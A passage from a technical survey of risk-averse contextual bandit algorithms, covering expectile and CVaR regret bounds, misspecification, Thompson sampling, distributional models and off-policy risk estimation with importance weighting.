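*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the offline approach to large action sets. Its algorithm, OE2D, chooses probabilities that balance the predicted loss from exploring against coverage, which measures how well data collected with those probabilities would reveal the value of each alternative. For a finite set of actions, coverage for action $a$ is at most $1/p(a)$, the quantity from the derivation above, and the algorithm reduces to FALCON. For smoothed regret, OE2D achieves the optimal order $\sqrt{(T/h)\log N}$ with only about $\log T$ refits, which no earlier method based on offline regression had done.

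Qin and Zhang also prove that any set of probabilities that scores well on their offline criterion scores nearly as well on the corresponding online one. This helps explain why inverse gap weighting works with both kinds of oracle, although the original proofs looked very different. Their results are for mean rewards too, but they also depend on the regression through its squared distance from the truth, so they should extend to expectiles in the same way.

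The main drawback of offline regression is that it assumes contexts come from a fixed distribution. Qin and Zhang relax this assumption slightly by letting the distribution change, as long as no context ever becomes more than $A$ times as likely as under some reference distribution. Their regret bound then grows by a factor of $A^{3/2}$, about 2.8 for $A = 2$. The online version has the safer guarantee for a service whose customers change completely over time.

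### Optimism with linear risk

Saux and Maillard's algorithm, LinUCB-CR, explores without randomising. It extends LinUCB, a standard method for linear bandits. LinUCB-CR describes each available action by a vector of $d$ features, which can include the context, and assumes that the action's risk is a weighted sum of those features. In each round, it computes a range of plausible risks for every action and picks the action whose range has the smallest lower bound.

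Suppose the predicted risks are again 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45, with margins of uncertainty of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. The lowest plausible risks are then 0.13, 0.10 and 0.25, so the algorithm picks the action with the predicted risk of 0.20. Inverse gap weighting does not use these margins and would pick that action with a probability of 0.125, however many times the learner had played it.

The margins come from a confidence set, a region that contains the true feature weights in every round with high probability. At the true weights, the slope of the expected error is zero, so the slopes of the observed errors average out to about zero over time. The learner can rule out any weights at which they clearly don't. For the mean, the region's shape depends only on the actions played, but for an expectile it also depends on the losses and on the weights under consideration, because the error's curvature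 differs between losses above and below the prediction. Saux and Maillard bound the resulting distortion by the curvature ratio, κ = (1 − q)/q.

For q below one half, their main regret bound is of order

$$\frac{\kappa\,d}{\sqrt{2q}}\,\sqrt{T}\,\log T,$$

apart from a constant for the noise. At q = 0.1 the factor in front of $d$ is about 20, compared with 1 for the mean. A modified exploration bonus reduces it to about 6.7, at the cost of using less information about the shape of the confidence set. Saux and Maillard conjecture that a more intricate design could improve the dependence on curvature further. They leave CVaR to later work.

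The number of actions partly determines which method has the better regret bound. For a linear class with $d$ features and $K$ actions, the bound for inverse gap weighting grows with $\sqrt{dK}$, while the bound for LinUCB-CR grows with $d$ and doesn't depend on $K$. With 50 features and three actions, these factors are about 12 and 50, which favours inverse gap weighting. With 5 features and 1,000 actions, they are about 71 and 5, which favours LinUCB-CR.

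Optimism is harder to extend beyond linear models because it needs a margin of uncertainty for each action in each context. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that general regression guarantees hold only on average over contexts, so they can't provide these margins. An earlier optimistic algorithm for general classes could have regret proportional to $T$ in the worst case. Farsang and colleagues avoid the problem by using inverse gap weighting, which needs only the predictions.

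Saux and Maillard tested their method on simulated data, including a problem with two actions, three features and a target expectile of q = 0.1. Over 500 runs, the regret of ordinary LinUCB grew in proportion to the number of rounds because it converged on the action with the better mean, while the regret of the expectile versions grew more and more slowly. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but Saux and Maillard designed the problem so that the mean and the expectile favoured different actions and the risk was exactly linear. They did not compare LinUCB-CR with inverse gap weighting, so the simulations don't show which learns faster.

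## What must the regression class contain for the guarantee to hold?

The regret bounds for inverse gap weighting assume realizability, but which function the regression class must contain depends on the method. Foster and Rakhlin assume the class contains the true mean loss of each action in each context. Farsang and colleagues assume instead that it contains the true risk, and a class that contains the true mean may not contain the true risk. A method that fits whole loss distributions needs a class that contains the true distribution. This is the strongest of the three assumptions, because the distribution determines both the mean and the risk.

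### Right for the mean, wrong for the tail

Suppose the context is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and an action's loss is $0.3+0.2x$ plus or minus $0.3x^2$, with equal probability. The mean loss is a straight line, so a linear class contains it. For a loss that is $s$ above or below its mean with equal probability, let $e$ be the distance from the mean up to the expectile. The balance condition is then $(1-q)(s-e)=q(s+e)$, so $e=(1-2q)s$. At q = 0.2 the expectile is

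$$0.3+0.2x+0.18x^2.$$

No straight line matches this curve. The best one is off by 0.0225 at some values of $x$, and more data can't reduce that error.

A class can also be right at one level of risk aversion and wrong at another. If the mean is $0.3+0.2x-0.18x^2$ and the spread is unchanged, the expectile is $0.3+0.2x$ at q = 0.2 and $0.3+0.2x+0.06x^2$ at q = 0.1. A linear class is therefore right for q = 0.2 but wrong for both q = 0.1 and the mean, so a team that changes q should check the class again. In this example, adding $x^2$ as a feature makes the class right at every q, because q affects only the coefficient of $x^2$.

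The same issue arises in Farsang and colleagues' house-pricing experiments. The seller earns the price $a$ if the house sells and nothing otherwise. Their regression function multiplies $a$ by a probability of sale from a truncated normal curve, which is the formula for expected revenue. If the true probability of sale is $p$, the expectile of revenue at $q = 0.2$ is $ap/(4-3p)$ instead of $ap$. A truncated normal curve with different parameters may come close but won't match exactly. Farsang and colleagues say they chose the function for convenience and it does not imply a model of how prices arise.

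### When the mean gives the same ranking

Suppose that in each context, every action's loss is its mean plus random noise with the same distribution for all actions. VaR, CVaR, the expectile and entropic risk all satisfy the translation axiom, so an action's risk under each measure equals its mean loss plus a constant that depends only on the noise. All four measures then rank the actions as the mean does, even if the noise is larger in some contexts than in others. A risk-aware learner can therefore choose differently from a risk-neutral one only if the spread or shape of the loss distribution depends on the action.

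The result extends to population risk. When the noise is the same for every action, the action with the lowest mean loss is also the least likely to produce a loss above any given threshold. Choosing that action in every context therefore minimises every monotone risk measure of the pooled losses.

When losses are either 0 or 1, such as whether a user ignores a recommendation, replacing the mean with the expectile also can't improve the choice of action, but it can make the regression harder. The probability $p$ of a loss of 1 determines the whole distribution, and the expectile and entropic risk both rise with $p$. VaR and CVaR never fall as $p$ rises, although they can give two actions the same score. At q = 0.2 the expectile is $4p/(1+3p)$. If $p$ increases linearly from 0.1 to 0.9, a linear class contains the mean but misses the expectile by as much as 0.085.

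### Where the proof uses realizability

The regret proof twice uses the assumption that the class contains the true risk function $f^*$. First, the oracle's guarantee covers only functions in the class, so $R$ limits how far the oracle's error exceeds that of $f^*$ only if the class contains $f^*$. Second, $f^*$ minimises the expected error in every context, so any prediction that differs from it has a higher expected error.

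If the class doesn't contain $f^*$, a prediction between the best function in the class and $f^*$ has a lower expected error than that function. The oracle can then have low or even negative regret without its predictions approaching the best function in the class.

This assumption lets the algorithm use ordinary regression, accept contexts in any order, and compete with the best action in each context. Methods that make no assumption about the loss model usually compete with the best policy in a given class, which is a weaker benchmark. If every policy in that class is poor, a learner can have low regret and still perform badly.

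Realizability also restricts an adversary who picks the loss distributions. Under the assumption of Farsang and colleagues, the adversary can change an action's distribution from round to round as long as the action's risk in each context stays the same. For example, action B's loss distribution has an expectile of 0.215 at q = 0.2, and so does a guaranteed loss of 0.215. The adversary could alternate between the two, or choose any distribution with that expectile, including one with a 6.4 percent chance of a loss of 1.0. The expectile regret bound still holds, but it doesn't control how often disasters happen, and CVaR at τ = 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.215 to 1.0.

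### How much regret does a wrong class add?

Suppose some function in the class is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean. Foster and Rakhlin show that their algorithm's regret then increases by at most $5\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, if the learner adjusts its gap weight for $\varepsilon$. The increase is proportional to $T$, so the average regret per round may never reach zero. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst-case error with a root-mean-square error over the contexts that occur, so a large error in a rare context matters less. The paper also cites a lower bound for linear bandits with $d$ features, which shows that a regret term growing like $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ is unavoidable in general.

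These results are for mean losses. Farsang and colleagues say in a footnote that misspecification is tolerable, citing Foster and colleagues. Foster and colleagues say, also in a footnote, that any strongly convex error function can replace squared error. Neither paper proves a misspecification bound for the expectile, but a short calculation gives one.

Let $q$ be at most one half. A prediction that misses the expectile by $d$ has an expected error between $qd^2$ and $(1-q)d^2$ above the minimum. A function within ε of the truth is therefore at most $(1-q)\varepsilon^2$ above the minimum in each round, and the oracle's total error exceeds that function's by at most $R$. If $S$ is again the expected total of the squared differences between predicted and true risk, then

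$$qS\le R+(1-q)\,\varepsilon^2T.$$

Inserting this into the earlier bound $\sqrt{2KTS}$ gives

$$\text{expected regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{2KTR}{q}}+\varepsilon T\sqrt{\frac{2K(1-q)}{q}}.$$

The bound for a known ε therefore carries over, but the same error adds more to it as risk aversion increases. Compared with its size at q = 0.5, the second term is twice as large at q = 0.2 and 4.4 times as large at q = 0.05. The calculation also requires an upper limit on the curvature of the error function. The expectile's error function has one, but strong convexity alone doesn't guarantee it, so the claim in Foster and colleagues' footnote is too broad for misspecified classes.

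With two actions and q = 0.2, the second term is 4ε per round. In the linear example, this is 0.09 if ε is the worst-case error of 0.0225, or about 0.054 if ε is the root-mean-square error with $x$ evenly spread. The best gap weight stops growing because the learner has to keep exploring to limit the damage from its wrong model. With ε = 0.0225, the weight stays below about 90 however long the learner runs.

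The actual regret can be much lower. A misspecified model of the right risk measure can even have much less regret than a perfectly specified model of the wrong one. Suppose the alternative to the variable action always has a loss of 0.49. Under the expectile at q = 0.2, the variable action is better when $x$ is below 0.61. A linear expectile model fitted to evenly spread data switches actions at about 0.58, which adds less than 0.0003 to the average regret. A linear model of the mean is perfectly specified but switches at 0.95, and its average regret is 0.026, about a hundred times as much.

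A larger class reduces ε but takes longer to learn. If a team replaces the linear class with a million candidate functions, one of which is correct, the earlier bound for finite classes limits regret to 0.21 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.021 over a million. The linear class's misspecification term stays at 0.054. By these bounds, the larger class becomes worthwhile after about 150,000 rounds.

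### Methods that allow for a wrong class

The learner needs to know ε to set the best gap weight, but Foster and colleagues note that nobody seems able to estimate ε without knowing the true mean. They instead run about $\log T$ copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different value of ε, and a master bandit algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each round. This achieves nearly the same regret as knowing ε in advance.

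This part of their result does not apply directly to the expectile. The master compares the copies by their observed losses, which are unbiased estimates of mean loss but not of the expectile. It would therefore tend to favour the copy with the lowest mean loss, even if another copy had lower risk.

A wrong class can also cause problems through the data the learner collects. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a context drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In terms of losses, the first action has a mean loss of 1 when the context is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above. The second always has a mean loss of 0.5. The learner fits a straight line for each action.

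The straight lines that best fit evenly spread data lead to the optimal choice in every context. In simulations, LinUCB gets close to these lines after a few hundred rounds and has low regret. It then plays the first action mostly in contexts above 0.5, where that action's loss is 0. As these data build up, the action's line moves away from the best fit for evenly spread data, and regret rises again. If all the data came from the optimal policy, the line would be flat at 0 and the learner would choose the first action in every context.

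Their algorithm, Epsilon-FALCON, avoids this by choosing actions uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds. It then restricts the regression to functions that fit the random data nearly as well as possible. If the class contains the true regression function, the regret has the same order as that of algorithms that assume realizability. Otherwise, the regret has an extra term that grows with $T$ and with the mean squared error of the best model in the class. The random rounds are a serious drawback for a risk-averse team because the algorithm chooses the most dangerous action as often as the safest one in them.

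A second paper, *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021), proposes returning to a good, safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. This approach needs neither a master algorithm nor a constrained regression. But both papers deal with mean rewards, and a policy with a good mean may have a bad tail. A version for tail risk would need to detect an increase in tail risk instead.

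### What can a team check?

The expectile's balance condition provides a test on held-out data, meaning observations that the team did not use to fit the model. For a predicted risk $v$ and an observed loss $L$, calculate

$$(1-q)(L-v)_+-q(v-L)_+.$$

If the predictions are right, this quantity averages zero in any group of contexts and actions. A positive average means the predicted risk is too low for that group. If all predictions in the group are off by the same amount, that amount lies between the average divided by $1-q$ and the average divided by $q$.

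An average over all the data is not very informative, because fitting a model with an intercept already makes it zero on the training data. In the linear example, the model predicts too little risk near $x=0$ and $x=1$ and too much in between, so the errors cancel. Near $x=1$, it predicts about 0.65 when the true expectile is 0.68. The average there is about 0.015, which implies an error between 0.019 and 0.075.

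A model that predicts the population expectile for everyone passes the test if the team groups observations only by predicted risk. Grouping by action and by important features of the context is more likely to expose the problem. The team can also check whether a richer model has a lower expectile error on the same held-out data, although in the linear example adding $x^2$ reduces that error by only about 1.5 percent.

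Other measures have similar tests. For VaR with a continuous loss, a share τ of held-out losses should exceed the prediction. For entropic risk, $e^{\beta(L-v)}$ should average 1, where $L$ is the loss and $v$ is the predicted risk. CVaR can't be tested alone, so the team has to check the VaR threshold as well.

Rare disasters make all of these tests slow. If the model predicts 0.215 for B but disasters happen 10 percent of the time instead of 5, it takes about 150 held-out plays of B before the average residual is typically two standard errors above zero. The learner may rarely play B in contexts where B looks risky, so collecting those plays could take a long time. A failed test shows that the predictions are wrong, but passing doesn't prove realizability, because realizability must hold for every context and action.

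### One risk value or a whole distribution?

A class of distributions lets a team change q or switch from the expectile to CVaR without fitting a new model. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) assume that their class contains the true loss distribution for every context and action, and they fit a distribution from the class by maximum likelihood. With $N$ candidate distributions, the fitting error is at most $\log N$, the same dependence on class size as in mean regression. They use the fitted distribution only to estimate the mean and leave risk-sensitive bounds to future work.

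Even a learner that cares only about the mean can benefit from this stronger assumption. The regret bound of Wang, Zhou and colleagues is smaller when the best achievable losses are low. In *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) prove bounds for algorithms of this kind that also shrink when the losses have low variance.

The disadvantage is that the class must describe the entire shape of the loss distribution. Suppose a team fits a normal distribution to B's losses. Maximum likelihood gives the correct mean, 0.0975, and standard deviation, 0.207. The fitted distribution's expectile at q = 0.2 is 0.211, close to the true 0.215. But its entropic risk at β = 5 is 0.205 instead of 0.431, and its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 0.52 instead of 1.0. A direct expectile regression needs no assumption about the shape and would converge to 0.215. More flexible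 distributions reduce this problem, but the class must then represent more quantities correctly. A histogram with 20 bins, for example, needs 19 probabilities for every context and action.

Wan and colleagues do not assume a correct loss model. They assume that an earlier policy's action probabilities are known, and they use data collected under that policy to estimate each candidate policy's pooled loss distribution. The same estimate works for every risk measure whose value changes at most in proportion to errors in the distribution. Their benchmark is the best policy in a chosen class, so the result can still be poor if the class contains no good policy.

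## How can a learner target CVaR when no single regression yields it?

A learner can estimate an action's whole loss distribution and compute CVaR from the estimate, which removes the need for an error function. This is difficult because CVaR depends on the part of the distribution that the learner sees least often. The approach is simplest without contexts, where the learner can collect many losses from each action and use their frequencies as the estimate.

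### A band around the observed distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the largest gap ε between the observed and true distribution functions. After $n$ independent losses, ε exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$, so with 95 percent confidence ε is at most about $1.36/\sqrt n$.

As shown earlier, a gap of ε moves CVaR by at most ε/τ when losses lie between 0 and 1. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) proves that for losses on any range, the bound is ε/τ times the width of the range. For losses between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.01, 10,000 observations give an error bound of 1.36, which is useless because CVaR also lies between 0 and 1. A million observations reduce the bound to 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 takes more than seven million.

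CVaR-UCB, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this band to explore. For losses, it raises the observed distribution function by ε, capped at 1, which is equivalent to replacing the worst fraction ε of the observed losses with 0. The learner then plays the action with the lowest resulting CVaR. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) applies the same shift in multi-step problems.

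Suppose the learner has played action B from the earlier examples 1,000 times and seen disasters in exactly 5 percent of the plays. At τ = 0.10, B's true CVaR is 0.525 and A's is 0.15. With ε at 0.043, the shift deletes most of the disasters and B's optimistic CVaR is 0.117, so the learner still chooses B. At this confidence level, it needs about 1,200 plays of B, including about 60 disasters, before it switches to A.

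A simpler method subtracts the worst-case error ε/τ from the observed CVaR and would switch after about 1,300 plays. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) reports bandit tests in which CVaR-UCB consistently outperformed two methods that subtract a margin.

### A smaller margin from the variance

The DKW band has the same width everywhere, although the upper end of the distribution is easier to estimate than the middle. Wang, Kallus and Sun's Bernstein-UCB algorithm uses this difference. It starts from the formula $c+E[(L-c)_+]/\tau$, which equals CVaR when $c$ is the VaR. At that threshold, the excess $(L-c)_+$ is positive with probability at most τ and never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most τ. The average of $n$ observations has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{\tau/n}$. Dividing by τ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{\tau n}$, compared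 with $1/(\tau\sqrt n)$ for the DKW bound.

For a single action and a failure probability δ, the margin that Bernstein-UCB subtracts from the observed CVaR is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\tau\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

With δ = 0.025, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence when errors can go in either direction, the two methods compare as follows at τ = 0.01:

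| Observations | DKW error bound | Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

In the example with τ = 0.10, Bernstein-UCB switches to A after about 710 plays of B, if it has already played A often enough to make A's margin negligible. The proof needs the second term in the formula for actions like B. An earlier algorithm, Brown-UCB, leaves this term out, and its guarantee holds only for continuous loss distributions.

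Actions with a low CVaR need even less data. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) bounds how far the observed CVaR can fall below the true one, and the bound is smaller when the true CVaR is smaller. At τ = 0.01 with 10,000 observations, the bound is about 0.45 if the true CVaR is 1 and about 0.12 if it is 0.05. A learner can't compute this bound directly because it doesn't know the true CVaR.

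### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a random but plausible loss distribution for each action, and plays the action that is best in that draw. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, adapted it to CVaR. For bounded losses, their algorithm B-CVTS does the following in each round:

1. It lists the losses observed so far for each action and adds one imaginary loss of 0, the best possible value.
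2. It gives the losses on each list random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of weights that add up to 1.
3. It computes the CVaR of each weighted list and plays the action with the lowest result.

Suppose the learner has played B twenty times and seen one disaster. At τ = 0.10, B's randomly weighted CVaR is below A's 0.15 only if the disaster's weight is below about 0.0105. This happens in 19 percent of draws, so the learner still plays B in about one round in five. After 100 plays with five disasters, it plays B in about 0.4 percent of rounds.

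Baudry and colleagues prove that this method is asymptotically optimal. In a fixed problem, a learner that performs well on all problems must play each inferior action at least about

$$\frac{\log T}{D}$$

times in $T$ rounds. Here $D$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples distinguish two distributions, between the action's true distribution and one with a CVaR as low as the best action's. For B, the closest such distribution has disasters 1.05 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and $D$ is about 0.039. In 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 235 plays of B, including about 12 disasters.

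B-CVTS reaches this minimum for continuous distributions with a known bound, and its companion M-CVTS does so when losses take finitely many known values. They were the first CVaR algorithms with such a guarantee. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of a very long run, so it doesn't ensure that disastrous losses will be rare early on.

The same procedure works with risk measures other than CVaR. Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, proved optimality for a broad class of measures, but only when losses take finitely many values. Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, extended the result to bounded losses with a bounded probability density. The proof groups observations into a fixed number of bins, so the complexity of the random weights doesn't grow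 with the data. The density condition excludes actions like B, whose losses take only two values.

Chang's main theorem, which covers sub-Gaussian losses (these can be unbounded but have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's), appears to have a flaw. Unbounded losses have no best possible value, so Chang drops the imaginary loss and plays every action once at the start. Suppose two actions have normally distributed losses, and the first loss observed for the better action is very high. Random weights have no effect on a single observation, so the better action's score stays at that high loss until the learner plays it again. The other action's scores settle near its true CVaR, so there is a positive probability that the learner never returns to the better action. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, which contradicts the theorem's logarithmic rate.

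Occasional forced plays would prevent this. The imaginary loss in the bounded version also prevents it, because even if B's first loss is 1.0, its weighted CVaR still falls below 0.15 in 1.5 percent of draws.

### Fitting a distribution for every context

A learner that may see each context only once can't rely on observed frequencies, so it needs a model that predicts a loss distribution from the context and action. DistCB, the contextual bandit algorithm of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, updates such a model after every round by maximum likelihood, which favours the candidate distributions that made the observed losses most probable.

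DistCB uses only the mean $\hat f(x,a)$ of each fitted distribution to choose actions. If $b$ is the action with the lowest predicted mean, every other action has probability

$$p(a)=\frac{\hat f(x,b)}{K\hat f(x,b)+\gamma\big(\hat f(x,a)-\hat f(x,b)\big)}.$$

With predicted mean losses of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45 and γ = 100, DistCB chooses the two worse actions with probabilities 0.028 and 0.005. Ordinary inverse gap weighting would give them 0.125 and 0.030. Exploration shrinks further as the lowest predicted loss approaches zero, which helps explain why DistCB has less regret when low losses are achievable.

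To target CVaR, a learner could keep the distribution model, compute each action's CVaR from it, and use those values in ordinary inverse gap weighting. A regret bound follows from results already covered.

### From distribution error to CVaR regret

The bound starts from the Hellinger distance between the true and fitted distributions. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, its square is

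$$D_H^2=\int\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\big)^2\,dy.$$

Suppose the model class has $N$ candidates and contains the true distribution. If the learner averages the candidates with weights proportional to their likelihoods, the expected sum of $D_H^2$ over all rounds is at most $\log N$. This holds even though the learner's choices determine which actions it observes.

The largest gap between two distribution functions is at most $D_H$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study risk measures that change by at most a constant $\Lambda$ times that gap. Such a measure therefore has an error of at most $\Lambda D_H$. For losses between 0 and 1, $\Lambda$ is the multiplier in the earlier bounds, such as 1/τ for CVaR. Inserting this error into the earlier bound for inverse gap weighting, $\sqrt{2KTS}$,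 gives an expected regret of at most

$$\Lambda\sqrt{2KT\log N}.$$

For CVaR, this grows with 1/τ. A further calculation, which is not in these papers, reduces the factor to $1/\sqrt\tau$ by using the small variance of the tail again. Let $Q$ be the distribution with the lower CVaR, $P$ the other one, $c$ the VaR under $Q$, and $g=(L-c)_+$. The two CVaRs differ by at most $\Delta/\tau$, where $\Delta=E_P[g]-E_Q[g]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

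$$\Delta^2\le 2D_H^2\big(E_P[g^2]+E_Q[g^2]\big)\le 2D_H^2(2\tau+\Delta),$$

because $g^2\le g$ and $E_Q[g]$ is at most τ. If Δ is at most τ, it follows that

$$(\text{CVaR error})^2\le\frac{6D_H^2}{\tau}.$$

If Δ is larger than τ, then $D_H^2$ is more than τ/6, so the right side exceeds 1, and the inequality still holds because a CVaR error can't be larger than 1. The expected regret is therefore at most

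$$\sqrt{\frac{12\,KT\log N}{\tau}}.$$

Apart from the constant and $\log N$, this bound matches the lower bound of Wang, Kallus and Sun for problems without contexts. It applies to per-context CVaR, and the contexts can come in any order. With three actions, 20 candidate distributions and τ = 0.05, the bound is 0.46 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.046 over a million. The corresponding bounds for the expectile at q = 0.2 are 0.12 and 0.012.

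Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, express the same trade-off through the decision-estimation coefficient. The learner chooses its action probabilities to minimise the worst case, over all possible truths, of its regret minus γ times the squared Hellinger error of its current estimate. The coefficient is this minimum. If it is small, the learner either has low regret or gets strong evidence that its estimate is wrong. With $K$ actions, the coefficient is proportional to $K/\gamma$ for mean losses and, by the calculation above, at most $3K/(\tau\gamma)$ for CVaR.

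### What reinforcement learning theorems imply for contexts

None of the papers in this section states a CVaR regret theorem for contextual bandits with a general model class, and Chang lists the contextual extension of Thompson sampling as an open problem. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses regret for a contextual bandit with CVaR in the objective, but its CVaR measures the learner's uncertainty about each action's mean reward. As data accumulate, this uncertainty disappears and each action's score approaches its mean reward, so the learner would eventually choose B over A.

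Several reinforcement learning theorems cover contextual bandits as a special case. In reinforcement learning, actions can affect later situations. A contextual bandit with randomly drawn contexts fits this framework as a two-step problem in which the context is drawn first and the learner then makes its only choice. The CVaR of the total loss in this problem is the population CVaR.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove a bound for problems in which part of the situation changes independently of the actions, as contexts do here. Applied to a contextual bandit with $M$ possible loss values and $N$ candidate functions, their theorem gives a population CVaR regret of order

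$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{MKT\log N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. In each round, the learner picks a threshold and then uses an ordinary exploring algorithm to reduce the mean excess above it. The class has to contain the true mean excess for every context, action and threshold, along with certain averages over contexts, but it doesn't need a full distribution model. The main drawback is computational, because the exploring algorithm searches through all functions that are consistent with the data, which is impractical for large classes.

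Other theorems require more adaptation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for general model classes, but they assume that the learner already knows the reward distribution for every state and action. A contextual bandit learner has to learn this distribution. A workaround is to treat the observed loss as a new state that follows the action, so that the unknown loss distribution becomes part of the unknown transitions between states.

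*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) uses the same workaround for problems with finitely many states. Its regret bound has a leading term proportional to $1/\sqrt\tau$ and, unlike an earlier bound by Wang, Kallus and Sun, doesn't require continuous losses. The remaining terms grow with $1/\tau$, so they can dominate in short runs.

### When the learner already knows the noise

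Prospect-theory bandits avoid most of this difficulty by assuming the learner knows the shape of each action's distribution. Dey and colleagues model a reward as an unknown mean plus noise, whose distribution can differ between actions. Their main algorithm first fits the mean by least squares and finds all mean functions consistent with the data. It then computes each action's prospect-theory score under the most favourable of these functions and plays the action with the best score. The fitting step doesn't use the risk measure, so a team can change the measure without changing how it learns the mean.

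This works because an error in the mean only shifts the distribution, which has a limited effect on the score. The same approach would work for CVaR. For linear means with $d$ features, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, as in the risk-neutral case.

For action B, the assumption gives the learner the noise distribution, so the learner already knows that disasters happen 5 percent of the time and how much worse they are than ordinary outcomes. A single loss of 0.05 is then enough to determine the rest of the distribution, because the only other mean that could have produced that loss is negative.

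When the learner must also learn the noise distribution, the regret bound of Dey and colleagues has an extra term inversely proportional to the lowest density of the noise anywhere in its range. Rare disasters make that density small and the term large, and the authors warn that the bound may then be far from the actual regret.

In their simulations of four settings with rare losses, the version that had to learn the noise had 20 to 26 times as much regret as the one that knew it. In the first setting, regret over 20,000 rounds was 902 for the version that learned the noise and 35 for the one that knew it, while a greedy method that always acted on its best-fitting model had a regret of 2,692. In a fifth setting, with rare gains, regret was 98,458 for the version that learned the noise and 50 for the one that knew it. A team can therefore expect the risk-neutral rate only if it already has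 good information about the tail, such as a long record of past losses from the same actions.

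## Can a tail-controlling policy be learned from logged data?

The methods so far learn by trying actions, so even the best of them cause some disasters while learning. A hospital or a database team often has thousands of records of what an earlier policy did, and learning from those records causes no new harm. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is meant for problems where experiments would be too expensive or unethical. Learning from a log is difficult because it contains losses only for the actions the earlier policy chose, and a new policy would often choose others.

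### Reweighting the old records

Suppose the earlier policy, called the logging policy, chose action $a$ in context $x$ with known probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. To evaluate a new policy π, give each record the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)},$$

so that an action counts for more if the new policy chooses it more often than the old one did. The estimated probability of a loss of at most $t$ is then

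$$\hat F(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{\ell_i\le t\}.$$

This is correct on average for every $t$ because multiplying by the weight replaces the old policy's probability for each action with the new policy's.

Here are five invented records. The new policy picks one action in each context, so a record has weight $1/\pi_0$ if its action matches that choice and 0 otherwise.

| Record | Logging probability of the action | Would the new policy pick it? | Weight | Loss |
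|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | No | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | Yes | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The estimate is 0.4 at a loss of 0.1, 0.8 at 0.2, and 6.5/5 = 1.3 at 0.9, but a probability can't exceed 1. The weights average 1 in the long run, but here they average 1.3 because the logging policy happened to choose the new policy's actions more often than expected.

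One repair is to clip the estimate at 1. The loss of 0.9 then has a probability of only 0.2, and the CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 0.48. Another is to self-normalise, dividing by the total weight instead of $n$. The loss of 0.9 then has a probability of 2.5/6.5 ≈ 0.38, and the CVaR is 0.74.

Clipping deserves some care here. The papers work with rewards, so their sum starts from the worst outcomes, and clipping removes probability from the best ones. With losses the sum starts from the best outcomes, and clipping cuts off the tail. The correct translation is to estimate the probability of exceeding each level,

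$$\hat G(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{\ell_i>t\},$$

and clip that at 1. The loss of 0.9 then keeps its full probability of 0.5, and the CVaR is 0.90. When the weights average less than 1, however, this version assigns the missing probability to a loss of 0, so it isn't cautious in every sample.

### One estimate for many risk measures

Off-policy risk assessment, a method from Huang and colleagues, estimates the new policy's loss distribution once and computes every risk measure from that estimate. If the estimated distribution function is within ε of the true one everywhere, each risk measure is off by at most ε times its sensitivity constant $L$, which is 1 for the mean and 1/τ for CVaR. These bounds all hold simultaneously, so a team can look at a hundred measures and levels without widening any interval. The guarantee applies to a single policy that the team fixed in advance.

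With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound on the error is

$$\varepsilon\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,E[w^2]\log(4/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4\,w_{\max}\log(4/\delta)}{n},$$

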